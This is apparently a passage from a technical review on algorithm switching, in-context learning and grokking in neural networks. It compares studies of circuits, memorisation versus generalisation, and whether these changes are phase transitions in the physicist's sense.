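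The model was already following the taught procedure before the middle phase. Lumbantobing and Situngkir tested this by blocking its attention to earlier parts of its written solution. Blocking a part that the next step needed harmed its predictions more than blocking an unrelated part. But the model often got the small calculations within the steps wrong, and these errors carried over into the final answer. During the middle phase, it got better at these calculations, so final accuracy rose steeply even though the order of the steps stayed the same. The model may still have changed how it did each calculation.

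### When the question changes and the network doesn't

All the changes so far happen during training. Sun and colleagues instead compared short and long sums in a finished model, Gemma-2-2b. Besides algorithmic phase transitions, they define stability. They call a model m ε-algorithmically stable on a set of tasks T if the distance ρ between its circuits for any two of the tasks is at most ε:

sup ρ(alg(m, t′), alg(m, t)) ≤ ε, for all t and t′ in T.

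Here alg(m, t) is again the model's smallest circuit for task t. "Sup" means the largest value over all pairs, so one pair of tasks with very different circuits is enough to make the model unstable. Stability isn't always desirable, since a good model should presumably use different circuits for addition and division.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each task is a combination of lengths, such as a four-digit number plus a two-digit number. Lengths from one to eight digits give 64 tasks. They first measured accuracy on 1,000 problems for each task. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it was higher if the longer number came first. From these results they proposed three classes. Symmetric tasks have two numbers of equal length, boundary tasks have at least one single-digit number, and interior tasks are all the others. By these definitions, adding two single-digit numbers is both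 symmetric and boundary.

They then used activation patching to find the attention heads that mattered in each task. They ran the model on one problem and saved the output of every head. Next they ran it on a second problem with a different answer, but replaced one head's output with the saved one. If this made the first problem's answer much more probable, that head carried information important for producing that answer. They repeated this for every head to measure how much each one influenced the answer in each task.

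The maps were generally similar within a class and different between classes. In symmetric tasks, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17. In boundary tasks, one group of influential heads was in the early layers and another was in the later ones, and which heads were influential also depended on which number was longer. In interior tasks, the influential heads were spread throughout the model and included many from the other two classes. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model combining those classes' circuits. The map for two single-digit numbers was unlike the others, and they suggest that the model recalls these sums.

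These results are weaker evidence of a change in algorithm than the definition suggests. The researchers chose the classes by looking at accuracy, and accuracy can affect the maps directly. If the model rarely gets a type of sum right, a patch has little correct behaviour to restore, and the influence scores may be mostly noise. Comparing only problems that the model answers correctly would help rule this out. The researchers also don't give a value for ε, so they never apply the formal test for a transition.

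Another weakness is that Sun and colleagues patched only attention heads, leaving out the hidden layers on the grounds that these mainly retrieve facts. In the small networks trained on modular addition, however, the hidden layer does much of the calculation, including the doubling of angles in the Pizza algorithm. Two tasks could use different heads to gather the digits and still add them in the same way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out the algorithm for any of the three classes.

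A follow-up paper, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), develops the idea into a way of predicting where a model will generalise. In three case studies, circuit stability, the consistency of a model's circuit across subtasks, helped predict different kinds of generalisation, such as to longer inputs. Stability is therefore useful even when the algorithm is unknown, but it doesn't show which algorithm Gemma uses for its sums.

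In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for months and other cyclic concepts. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. It also represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't add on that circle as a Clock would. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this mechanism as several circles working together, with periods from 2 to 100, and cautions against thinking of it as a single self-contained device.

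The unused circle of months is another reason not to infer an algorithm from a pattern in the representations. Fu and colleagues found an even clearer example in an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on ordinary text. Its number embeddings had a stronger wave with period 10 than those of a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier couldn't recover the last digit from them. Even the raw frequencies of numbers in the text contain such waves.

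The findings on Llama and Gemma are compatible. Feucht and colleagues varied the subject of the question and examined the features that carry the sum, while Sun and colleagues varied the length of the numbers and compared which heads mattered. A model could use the same addition mechanism across subjects and still gather the digits differently for long numbers. Researchers could test this by tracing the same waves through one model, including its hidden layers, for sums of one to eight digits.

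## Do networks that learn from examples in the input switch algorithms?

Networks that learn from examples in the input do switch algorithms in several simple set-ups, both during training and when researchers vary the number of tasks in the training data. A network trained on modular addition can store the rule in its weights because the rule never changes. In in-context learning, the rule differs from one input to the next, so the network has to work it out from solved examples in the input while its weights stay fixed. The best evidence for a switch comes from networks that predict random sequences, because their outputs and attention patterns change together.

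### Fitting a line from examples

Many of these studies use linear regression. Each sequence has a hidden list of numbers, w, and contains pairs (x, y), where y is the dot product of w and x, usually plus some noise. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Several textbook methods solve this problem but make slightly different predictions, so researchers can check which one the network's outputs match. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) made an early comparison with least squares, nearest neighbours and simple averaging.

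Suppose w is a single number, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the only example so far is x = 2, y = 6.2. Least squares takes the w that fits best, 3.1. Ridge regression also penalises large values of w, which lowers the estimate to 6.2 × 2/(2² + 0.25), or about 2.92. A network trained only on sequences with w = 1 or w = 3.5 could use 3.5. If the next x is 10, the three methods predict 31, 29.2 and 35.

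With more dimensions, the ridge estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, Y contains their answers, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on problems without noise. They compared predictions where there were fewer examples than dimensions, because the examples then don't fully determine w. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. They saw a similar shift when they increased the length of the internal vectors.

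The three methods may, however, be points on one scale rather than separate algorithms, with λ falling as the network gets deeper. A single gradient step from w = 0 gives a multiple of XᵀY, and so does ridge regression when λ is very large. The one-layer match was also poor in absolute terms. Akyürek and colleagues found that a small separate network could recover XᵀY from a trained network at around layer 7 and the least-squares w at around layer 12. But they chose these quantities because they expected both gradient descent and ridge regression to compute them, so finding them doesn't show which method the network uses.

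### How many tasks are enough?

Memorising and generalising are easier to tell apart. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, fixed a set of M different lists w and generated every training sequence from one of them. The examples were always fresh, but the tasks repeated. The lowest possible training loss comes from memorising all M lists and estimating which one produced the current examples:

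ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + ... + p_M w_M.

The weight pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is the total squared error of wᵢ on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This method does badly if the true w isn't in the set. For a new w drawn from the same distribution, the best method is ridge regression with λ = σ².

In eight dimensions, networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising method. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression and began to solve new tasks. This change was smooth for a fixed amount of training. Training on more sequences per task made the networks less like ridge regression when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but more like it when there were 32,768 or more, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the change would become a sharp algorithmic phase transition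 with unlimited data per task.

They also followed smaller networks during training, where the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below the threshold, the outputs first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. For up to 1,024 tasks, the number of training steps before this turn was roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled it. Above the threshold, the networks were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps, long after the formula predicts they would turn away. The learning rate shrank towards the end of these runs, so some networks might have turned away under different training.

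Larger networks had higher thresholds, up to a point, and stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Both results would make sense if the threshold depended on how many tasks a network can store.

### A general solution that fades

At the turning point, a memorising solution replaces the general one, the reverse of what happens in grokking. This also differs from ungrokking, where researchers switch the network to a smaller training set, because here the set of tasks stays the same throughout.

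Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this reversal with two-layer transformers trained on between one and 32,768 tasks, or on unlimited tasks. They recorded each network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at many points in training, then applied principal component analysis. The second component roughly matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the analysis included neither method. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the path of the predictions over training bent towards ridge regression before it reached the memorising solution. The first two components covered only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks also differed in ways that these components don't capture.

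Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, a solution with loss L and complexity c has a total cost of about

nL + c log n

after n examples, and the solution with the lowest cost is preferred. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than memorising but a complexity 20 lower. It then has the lower cost up to about 20,000 examples (apart from the first one or two), after which memorising does, because n grows faster than log n. The researchers estimated the complexity of their trained networks, and the results supported this account. The formula describes Bayesian inference, though, so applying it to gradient descent is an analogy.

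### Four ways to continue a random sequence

Park and colleagues replaced regression with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities defines each chain. They generated K of these tables, each with ten states, for values of K between 4 and 2,048, and trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from them.

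A network can predict the next state in at least four ways. It can memorise the K tables and identify which one is in use, or estimate probabilities from the current sequence alone. In either case, it can use how often each state occurs or how often each pair of neighbouring states occurs.

For example, take a chain with two states and the sequence A B A B A B A. Suppose that training included two chains, one that changes state with probability 0.9 at every step and one that does so with probability 0.5. The four methods then give these predictions:

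| Method | Calculation | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | B is 3 of 7 states: (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) | 0.44 |
| Generalise from pairs | B followed A 3 times out of 3: (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Memorise, identify by single states | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so average 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Memorise, identify by pairs | Six changes in a row make the first chain 34 times as likely | 0.89 |

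The generalising methods add 1 to each count so that a short sequence can't produce a probability of zero. Memorising with pairs works best on chains from the training set, while generalising from pairs works best on new chains.

To find out which method a network was using, Park and colleagues shuffled the order of the states in the input, which changes the pairs but not the single-state counts. They also gave the network sequences from new chains and checked whether its predictions were closer to the tables from training than to other random tables. These tests divided their map of training time and K into four regions, and in each region the network's outputs matched the predictions of the corresponding method.

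The researchers then modelled the outputs as a weighted average of all four methods, and the fit was almost perfect. With K = 64, the largest weight moved from generalising with single states to generalising with pairs, then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to memorising with pairs. They describe this as a competition between algorithms. Generalising fades because memorising eventually gives a lower loss on the training chains. As a check, they used weights fitted only on training chains to predict the network's performance on new chains, and the predictions followed the actual rise and fall.

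This makes it harder to dismiss the weights as a convenient summary, but a good fit to a mixture of outputs doesn't show that the network runs four separate circuits. They also have preliminary evidence from inside the network. They could reconstruct transition tables from its hidden units when it was memorising, but not when it was generalising from pairs.

The boundaries depend on the network and the data. When the internal vectors were four times as long, generalising from pairs appeared only with 16 times as many chains. With only two states per chain, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains, probably because the tables were easy to memorise.

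### Looking for the circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced this map and identified a circuit for each of its four regions. Their transformer also had two layers and read sequences of up to 256 states. They trained copies with K from 8 to 1,024 for a million steps each, then compared the outputs of checkpoints saved during training with those of the four methods, on both training chains and new ones.

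The order in which the methods appeared depended on K. Almost every network began by generalising from single states.

| Number of chains | What followed |
|---|---|
| Low | Memorising with single states, then gradually with pairs |
| Middle | An abrupt change to generalising from pairs, then a slow drift to memorising with pairs |
| High | An abrupt change to generalising from pairs, which then persisted |

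Gibson and colleagues also directly measured how much attention each position in the first layer paid to the state just before it, which a network needs in order to use pairs. In the second layer, they measured attention to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. If the current state is A, for example, these are the states that came after each previous A. Together, the two steps form an induction head, a known circuit for continuing patterns. The researchers also calculated how many positions each layer effectively attended to.

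These quantities serve as order parameters and changed at nearly the same places as the outputs. In both pair-based methods, the first layer attended strongly to the previous state. In the second layer, generalising networks showed focused, induction-type attention, while memorising ones spread their attention over the whole sequence. Attention patterns can't distinguish the two single-state methods, because the first layer averages over the sequence in both.

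To separate the algorithms, the team traced their circuits. They treated the network as a graph of 23 connections and replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences. If this changed the predictions a lot, they kept the connection in the circuit. They then cut all the other connections at once, made small corrections, and found that the reduced networks kept much of their performance. The circuit that generalises from single states makes almost no use of the current state. The circuit that memorises combines the current state with the averaged counts to retrieve a stored table.

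The circuit for memorising with pairs was new. Its early layers turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

v = (1/n) × the sum of f(previous state, current state) over the n pairs.

The last hidden layer then predicts the next state from v and the current state. Gibson and colleagues call v a task vector because it indicates which chain is in use. The function f must be nonlinear, since the average of a linear function would depend only on how often each state appears.

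To test this, they took v from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. This is strong evidence that the network uses v to select a stored table, much stronger than a match between outputs would be.

### Why generalising from pairs appears suddenly

An induction head only works if both attention layers do their part. Gibson and colleagues analysed this with a simplified transformer in which two numbers matter most. One, δ, sets the first layer's attention to the previous state, and the other, β, sets how strongly the second layer looks for matches. Close to the single-state solution, the loss is roughly

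L₀ − c₁β − c₂δ − c₃βδ,

where L₀ is the loss of that solution. The product βδ is tiny while both numbers are small, so the network would barely move if it depended on this term alone. The terms with c₁ and c₂ provide a weak but steady push. For δ, the push comes from a small statistical accident: a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Once β and δ are large enough, the loss falls steeply.

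Removing this accidental correlation from the sequences made δ grow with the square of time, as the theory predicts, instead of in proportion to time. The theory also predicts how the delay depends on sequence length, and a more standard transformer matched that prediction when trained with a simple optimiser. More sophisticated optimisers, including the one used for the main map, add effects that the theory doesn't cover.

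### A race and a storage limit

Two values of K separate the low, middle and high cases. The lower one, K₁*, is about 94. Near this value, almost all networks trained with different seeds either formed an induction head early or hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain K₁* as a race. An induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions, a and b:

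p = θp_a + (1 − θ)p_b.

Training raises θ if circuit a predicts better. The gradient that improves circuit a is multiplied by θ, and the gradient that improves circuit b is multiplied by 1 − θ. The circuit that is ahead therefore learns faster and slows down the other, so a small early lead can decide the outcome.

They tested this in two ways. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state roughly doubled K₁*. Giving the last hidden layer the identity of the chain in use, which speeds up memorising, raised K₁* about tenfold. The first test is especially informative because it changes only how fast part of the network learns, not what the network can compute, so a storage limit alone wouldn't explain its result.

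The upper threshold, K₂*, does seem to be a storage limit. Between the two thresholds, a network generalises for a while and then starts to memorise. The length of this period grows roughly as

(K₂* − K)⁻²,

with K₂* at about 7,000. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains makes generalisation last four times as long, and going to 6,000 makes it last 36 times as long. Above K₂*, the network should never switch to memorising.

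K₂* is an extrapolation, because no finite run can show that a network will never memorise. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. To find what sets the limit, the researchers built a smaller model containing only the parts needed for a task vector. Its limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the vector, provided the vector was too short to hold a whole transition table. Removing a hidden layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions lowered the limit tenfold, while changing the depth of the part that builds the vector made little difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right table rather than identifying the chain.

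The threshold in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments looks more like K₂* than K₁*. Below it, networks approached the general solution and then moved away from it, and larger networks generally had higher thresholds. Nobody seems to have repeated the altered-learning-speed tests on regression, which could show whether a lower threshold exists there too.

The smaller model also showed a weakness in using reference methods to identify algorithms. With enough chains and a long enough task vector, it generalised from pairs almost perfectly without an induction head. A full transformer could also show all four regions when the researchers forced its second layer to spread its attention evenly. Two different circuits can therefore produce the same outputs, as with the Clock and the Pizza, and a map based on outputs alone would put both circuits in one phase.

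### Modular arithmetic with an unknown rule

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, combined in-context learning with modular arithmetic. In each sequence, the network sees triples x, y, z that follow the rule

z = ax + by (mod 29),

but it never sees a and b. If x = 1 and y = 0 give 5, then a is 5. If x = 0 and y = 1 give 3, then b is 3. The answer for x = 2 and y = 4 is then 10 + 12 = 22. There are 841 possible rules, and the researchers trained on some of them, using only part of the table of (x, y) pairs. By varying both amounts, they found four outcomes:

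| Outcome | New pairs, trained rules | Trained pairs, new rules | New pairs, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises both | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Generalises to new pairs | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Generalises to new rules | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Generalises to both | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Six-layer networks began to solve new rules when trained on about 256 rules. As they improved on new rules, they got worse on the training rules. The team takes this as a sign that the networks had switched from choosing from a list of memorised rules to calculating a and b from the examples. That is plausible, but the four outcomes are defined by accuracy, so the map alone doesn't establish a change of algorithm.

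Generalisation could also fade here. When trained on 256 rules, the six-layer network learned to solve new rules but later lost most of this ability. A four-layer network kept a better balance, and a two-layer network didn't learn to solve new rules from 256. This fits the regression and Markov results, in which larger networks memorise more easily.

The team selected rules in related groups of four and gave every rule the same number of sequences in each batch, because networks trained on randomly mixed batches learned nothing. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), a follow-up on the same task, explains that related rules let the network build on structure it has already learned. The threshold of 256 rules may therefore depend on how the team selected the rules and balanced the batches.

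He, Doshi and colleagues also report that deeper networks, once trained, switch algorithms as the number of examples in the input grows.

### Algebra with symbols that change meaning

In all these arithmetic tasks, each number keeps its own symbol, so a network can learn to place the numbers on circles. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this possibility by giving the symbols new meanings in every sequence. The letter q might stand for 1 in one sequence and 7 in the next. A sequence lists up to 200 facts, such as qr = s, from groups with up to ten elements, and the network has to complete further facts. A four-layer transformer got nearly all of them right when it had enough facts, and it also worked on groups it hadn't trained on.

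The network uses several strategies instead of circles. The simplest is to copy the answer if the same question has already appeared. If only the reversed question has appeared, the network copies that answer, which is right whenever order doesn't matter. It can also recognise the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition.

Another strategy is cancellation. In a group with three elements q, r and s, suppose the sequence contains qr = s and qs = q. Combining q with different elements must give different results, so qq can't be s or q and must be r. The network therefore has to track which symbols belong to the group and which results q has already produced.

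Todd and colleagues tested the strategies on specially constructed sequences. The network scored at least 92% on each of these four strategies, but only about 60% on questions that required chaining several facts together. Interventions gave more direct evidence for the successful strategies. For example, a single attention head did most of the copying, and when the researchers inserted a false fact, that head promoted the false answer too.

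The skills appeared in a consistent order across training runs:

| Order | Skill | How it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting the equals signs and commas | Sharp drop in loss |
| 2 | Knowing which symbols belong together, and favouring the two symbols in the question | Soon afterwards |
| 3 | Copying answers, then copying from reversed questions | Sharp drop in loss |
| 4 | Cancellation and recognising the identity | Gradually, in parallel |
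| 5 | Chaining facts | Last, and only partly |

The fourth step probably builds on the second. When a question contains the identity element, one attention head promotes both symbols in the question and another suppresses the identity. Promotion appears early and gets about half of these questions right, and suppression comes later. Cancellation also combines an early skill, listing the group's members, with a later one, ruling some of them out.

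It is less clear how sudden the later steps are. Todd and colleagues describe cancellation and identity recognition as improving gradually, but also report an abrupt rise in accuracy on questions the network can't answer by copying. Those two strategies can solve about two-thirds of such questions.

Most of these steps add a strategy without replacing an earlier one. The trained network still copies when it can, giving an exact match priority over a reversed one. When neither is available, the copying head no longer strongly promotes an answer, and the network uses its other strategies. So even after training, the network's procedure depends on the facts in the input.

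## Are these phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

Current evidence only partly supports calling these phase transitions in the physicist's sense. Calculations for simplified networks show a first-order transition as a setting varies, and one large set of experiments favours a true transition over a gradual change. Neither result covers the jump in accuracy during a single training run, where only training time varies.

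### What physics requires

A phase transition in physics needs an order parameter, a condition that the experimenter can vary, and a system whose size can grow without limit. For water and steam, the order parameter could be the density and the condition the temperature. In their summary of the standard theory, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, write the probability that the order parameter has the value Φ as

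probability of Φ ∝ e^(−dS(Φ)).

Here d is the size of the system, such as its number of particles, and S is a smooth function that doesn't depend on d. The minima of S are called wells, and the system is most likely to be near the deepest one.

Suppose S has two equally wide wells that differ in depth by 0.01. If d is 100, the deeper well is only about 2.7 times as likely as the other, so both states are common. If d is 10,000, it is e^100 times as likely, and the other state practically never occurs. A slight change in temperature that makes the other well deeper then changes the state completely. In a finite system this change is always a little gradual, and it becomes perfectly sharp only as d goes to infinity.

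In a first-order transition, the two wells are some distance apart, so the order parameter jumps from one value to another. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes continuously, but fluctuations at the transition grow without limit as the system gets larger. A crossover stays smooth at any system size, however steep it looks.

This theory describes systems at equilibrium, whose history no longer matters. A network that groks, by contrast, changes suddenly while its data and training settings stay fixed. Similarly, very pure water cooled to −5 °C can stay liquid for a while and then suddenly freeze. The freezing is abrupt, but the phase transition is defined by temperature and lies at 0 °C. A late jump in one training run could likewise be a delayed response to an equilibrium transition. It could also come from accelerating growth, like that of the frequencies within a hidden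 unit, which requires no transition.

### Four regions on a map of settings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, drew phase diagrams whose four regions other researchers still use. They trained each network for up to 100,000 steps and sorted the results as follows:

| Region | Training accuracy passes 90% | Test accuracy passes 90% | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
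| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Liu and colleagues' simplest network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, the layers that turn it into an answer. One map varies the learning rates of the embedding and the decoder. The others fix the embedding's learning rate and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. If the decoder learns quickly and the embedding slowly, the network memorises the training sums before the embedding becomes organised. If the decoder learns quickly under strong weight decay, the network ends in the confusion phase, where it can't even fit the training sums. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation on these maps, so they regard it as a result of badly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on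 addition modulo 53, they removed the delay in generalisation entirely with strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

These four regions describe performance rather than algorithmic phases. Networks in the comprehension and grokking regions all learn a generalising solution, quite possibly the same one, and differ only in how long they take.

The boundaries also depend on the chosen cut-offs. Tian and colleagues use the same four names, but they count a run as comprehension if its test accuracy is at least 50% when its training accuracy reaches 95%. Suppose a network reaches 95% on the training examples at step 500, when its test accuracy is 60%, and passes 95% on the test examples at step 3,000. This run is probably grokking by the first definition but comprehension by Tian and colleagues' definition.

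The theory behind the maps is closer to physics. Liu and colleagues call it an effective theory, meaning a simplified description that leaves out most of the details, in this case the decoder. They apply it to ordinary addition without a modulus. If the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, the decoder has to give the same answer twice, which is easiest if the two sums of embeddings coincide:

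E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉.

The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. The theory replaces the real training loss with the average squared violation of such equations, divided by the total squared length of the embeddings. With enough equations, the only solution is a line of evenly spaced numbers, which lets the network also add pairs that weren't in its training data. If there are too few equations, many irregular arrangements also satisfy them all, so training need not produce the line.

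For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the line becomes the likely outcome when the training set contains about 40% of the 55 distinct sums, and results from trained networks matched this. The theory also predicts how long generalisation is delayed. Deviations from the line shrink exponentially, and the slowest one shrinks faster when there are more equations, so networks generalise earlier with more data.

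A rough count explains the figure of 40%. The ten embeddings must satisfy eight independent equations, because the line's position and spacing remain free. A random 22 of the 55 sums (40%) have about 13.5 different answers. Each sum after the first with a given answer provides one equation, so the 22 sums provide about 22 − 13.5 = 8.5 equations, slightly more than the eight needed.

The same count for the numbers 0 to 99 gives a threshold of 4–5%. The threshold in the amount of data is real, but as a share of the table it moves towards zero as the task grows. A test of how the transition behaves at large sizes has to allow for this shift.

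### How a distribution over weights gains new wells

Rubin and colleagues give the most explicit argument for a first-order transition. They consider networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until the weights reach equilibrium. The weights then follow a fixed probability distribution, the same one that Bayesian inference would give. Rubin and colleagues study how this distribution changes with the number of examples, the amount of noise or the width of the network, rather than with training time.

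In their modular-addition model, each hidden unit squares its input, and the training data are the complete table. For one frequency in one unit, let Φ be the squared size of the wave in the unit's input weights. If the waves for the two numbers are equally strong, the function S reduces to

S(Φ) = Φ − cΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³,

and the modulus p takes the place of the size d. The first term is the cost of weight decay. The second is the benefit of reducing the error, and it contains a square because a unit needs a wave for each of the two numbers before it can help. The third is an additional penalty of strength γ, which stops the wave from growing without limit. Rubin and colleagues chose this penalty for mathematical convenience, and they report similar behaviour with a more natural one.

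The number c increases as the noise falls. Setting γ to 3 gives simple values that show what happens then:

| c | Position of the second well | Height of the second well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | None | – |
| 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.19 | −0.24 |

The well at Φ = 0, where the unit does not respond to the frequency, always has height zero. A second well appears away from it and becomes deeper when c passes 2. The value of Φ at the deepest well therefore jumps from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between, which makes the transition first-order.

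The jump is sharper when the modulus p is larger. At c = 1.8, the second well is about 3% as likely as the first when p = 23, and less than 10⁻²⁷ times as likely when p = 401.

The whole network changes less abruptly than this suggests, because c also depends on the remaining error. When some units move to the second well, the error shrinks, which lowers c and keeps the two wells level. The rest of the units therefore don't all follow at once, and the share in the second well grows gradually. Rubin and colleagues compare this to a mixture of vapour and droplets. When vapour is compressed, the first droplets to form relieve the pressure, so the vapour doesn't all condense at once.

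The network therefore passes through three phases as the noise falls. At first all units are in the well at zero, then they are split between that well and a new one, and finally all are in the new one. For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The remaining error falls by about 30% over this range.

The figures for modular addition come from solving the equations numerically, but the team also trained real networks on a second task, where the target is a linear function of the input plus a small cubic correction, both along one hidden direction. Across 200 networks at each size, learning of the cubic part began at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the onset was sharper in larger systems. The distribution of the units' weights also developed the predicted extra wells. Learning the cubic part took 3,000 examples,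 compared with roughly 500,000 for a network with fixed features.

This is good evidence that a first-order transition can occur in feature learning, but it leaves out much of what makes grokking distinctive. The modular model uses a complete table, so there are no unseen sums with which to tell memorising from generalising. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation used for both models also removes the gap between training and test performance, though they report in an appendix that the same features form with limited data. Most importantly, the theory describes equilibrium, so it can't predict a delay before generalisation.

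A theory of the training path would have to fill that gap. In *Progress Report*, Lin (2026) revisited the equilibrium calculation and added a dynamical one for modular arithmetic. She started from the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a network trained on modular arithmetic, the table's main directions had lined up with the waves. She wanted to know whether theory could explain this and whether it should happen in other tasks. According to the post's full title, her team has since given the approach a lower priority as a way of finding features.

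### Weighing loss against complexity

The cost formula that Carroll and colleagues applied to in-context regression comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed. In the theory's own terms, the cost of a solution is its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient, the theory's measure of complexity. (The letter λ has nothing to do with weight decay here.)

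The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the allowed range of w is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the minimum is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Two solutions in the same network can therefore have different complexities even though they have the same number of weights.

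The formula follows from this definition. With n examples, Bayesian inference can't distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so the region around a solution that fits equally well has a volume of about n^(−λ). The fit to the data contributes a factor of e^(−nL). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a learning coefficient 10 lower. Their free energies are equal when

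0.01n = 10 log n,

which happens near n = 9,100. The preferred phase changes there.

The change happens over a range of dataset sizes. The simple solution is 100 times as probable as the complex one at about 8,600 examples and one-hundredth as probable at about 9,600, so the switch takes about 1,000 examples, or roughly 11% of the number at which it occurs. If the difference in learning coefficients is 100 instead of 10, the balance point moves to about 117,000 examples, but the switch still takes only about 1,000, or less than 1%. Larger differences in complexity thus make the transition relatively sharper, as larger system size does in physics.

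The theory, though, describes what happens as the amount of data changes, whereas a grokking experiment keeps it fixed. The run with p = 113 used the same 3,800 or so sums throughout training, so n never passed a balance point. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) mentions work that links stages of training to changes in the degeneracy of the loss, which λ measures. But the formula doesn't predict whether or when a network trained by gradient descent will change from one solution to another.

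Training can differ from Bayesian inference for two main reasons. The free energy depends on the whole volume of weights around a solution, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and uses only the local slope, so it may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. The loss can also contain saddles, points where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down, and a network can spend most of its training near them. When it leaves a saddle, the loss may drop suddenly even though the solution with the lowest free energy has not changed. That solution can also change while the network stays where it is.

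### A universality class from a curve?

Physicists assign transitions to universality classes, groups of systems that behave in the same way near a continuous transition even if they are made of very different materials. They do this by comparing critical exponents. For example, just below a magnet's critical temperature, its magnetisation grows as a power of the distance from that temperature. This exponent is 1/2 in mean-field theory, which replaces each particle's neighbours with their average, and about 0.33 in the three-dimensional Ising model of a magnet.

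Truong (2026), in *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, places grokking in the Landau–Ginzburg mean-field class. The claim is based on 90 runs of a two-layer transformer, with p equal to 23, 31 or 41. In the 89 runs that generalised, test accuracy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, roughly followed the curve

y = ½(1 + tanh((t − t₀)/τ)),

where t₀ is the time of grokking and τ is 500 steps. The curve explained 93% of the variation in individual runs and 79% when all the runs were aligned and averaged.

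The same curve appears in Landau–Ginzburg theory as the profile of a wall between two regions, such as oppositely magnetised parts of a magnet. But that profile describes how magnetisation changes across space, not how anything changes over time. It is also the ordinary logistic curve in another notation:

½(1 + tanh x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

A quantity follows this curve whenever its growth rate is proportional to both its current value and how far it is from its maximum, as in simple models of an epidemic or a population. The fit therefore shows that accuracy in these networks rises in an S-shape over a broadly similar number of steps. It contains no critical exponent, and many processes without a phase transition would pass the same test. The curve fits the average less well because accuracy rises slowly before the main jump, which a symmetrical curve can't reproduce.

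The classification is also inconsistent. One figure caption gives the class as "mean-field / Ising-1D", but the two are different, and the one-dimensional Ising model has no phase transition above absolute zero.

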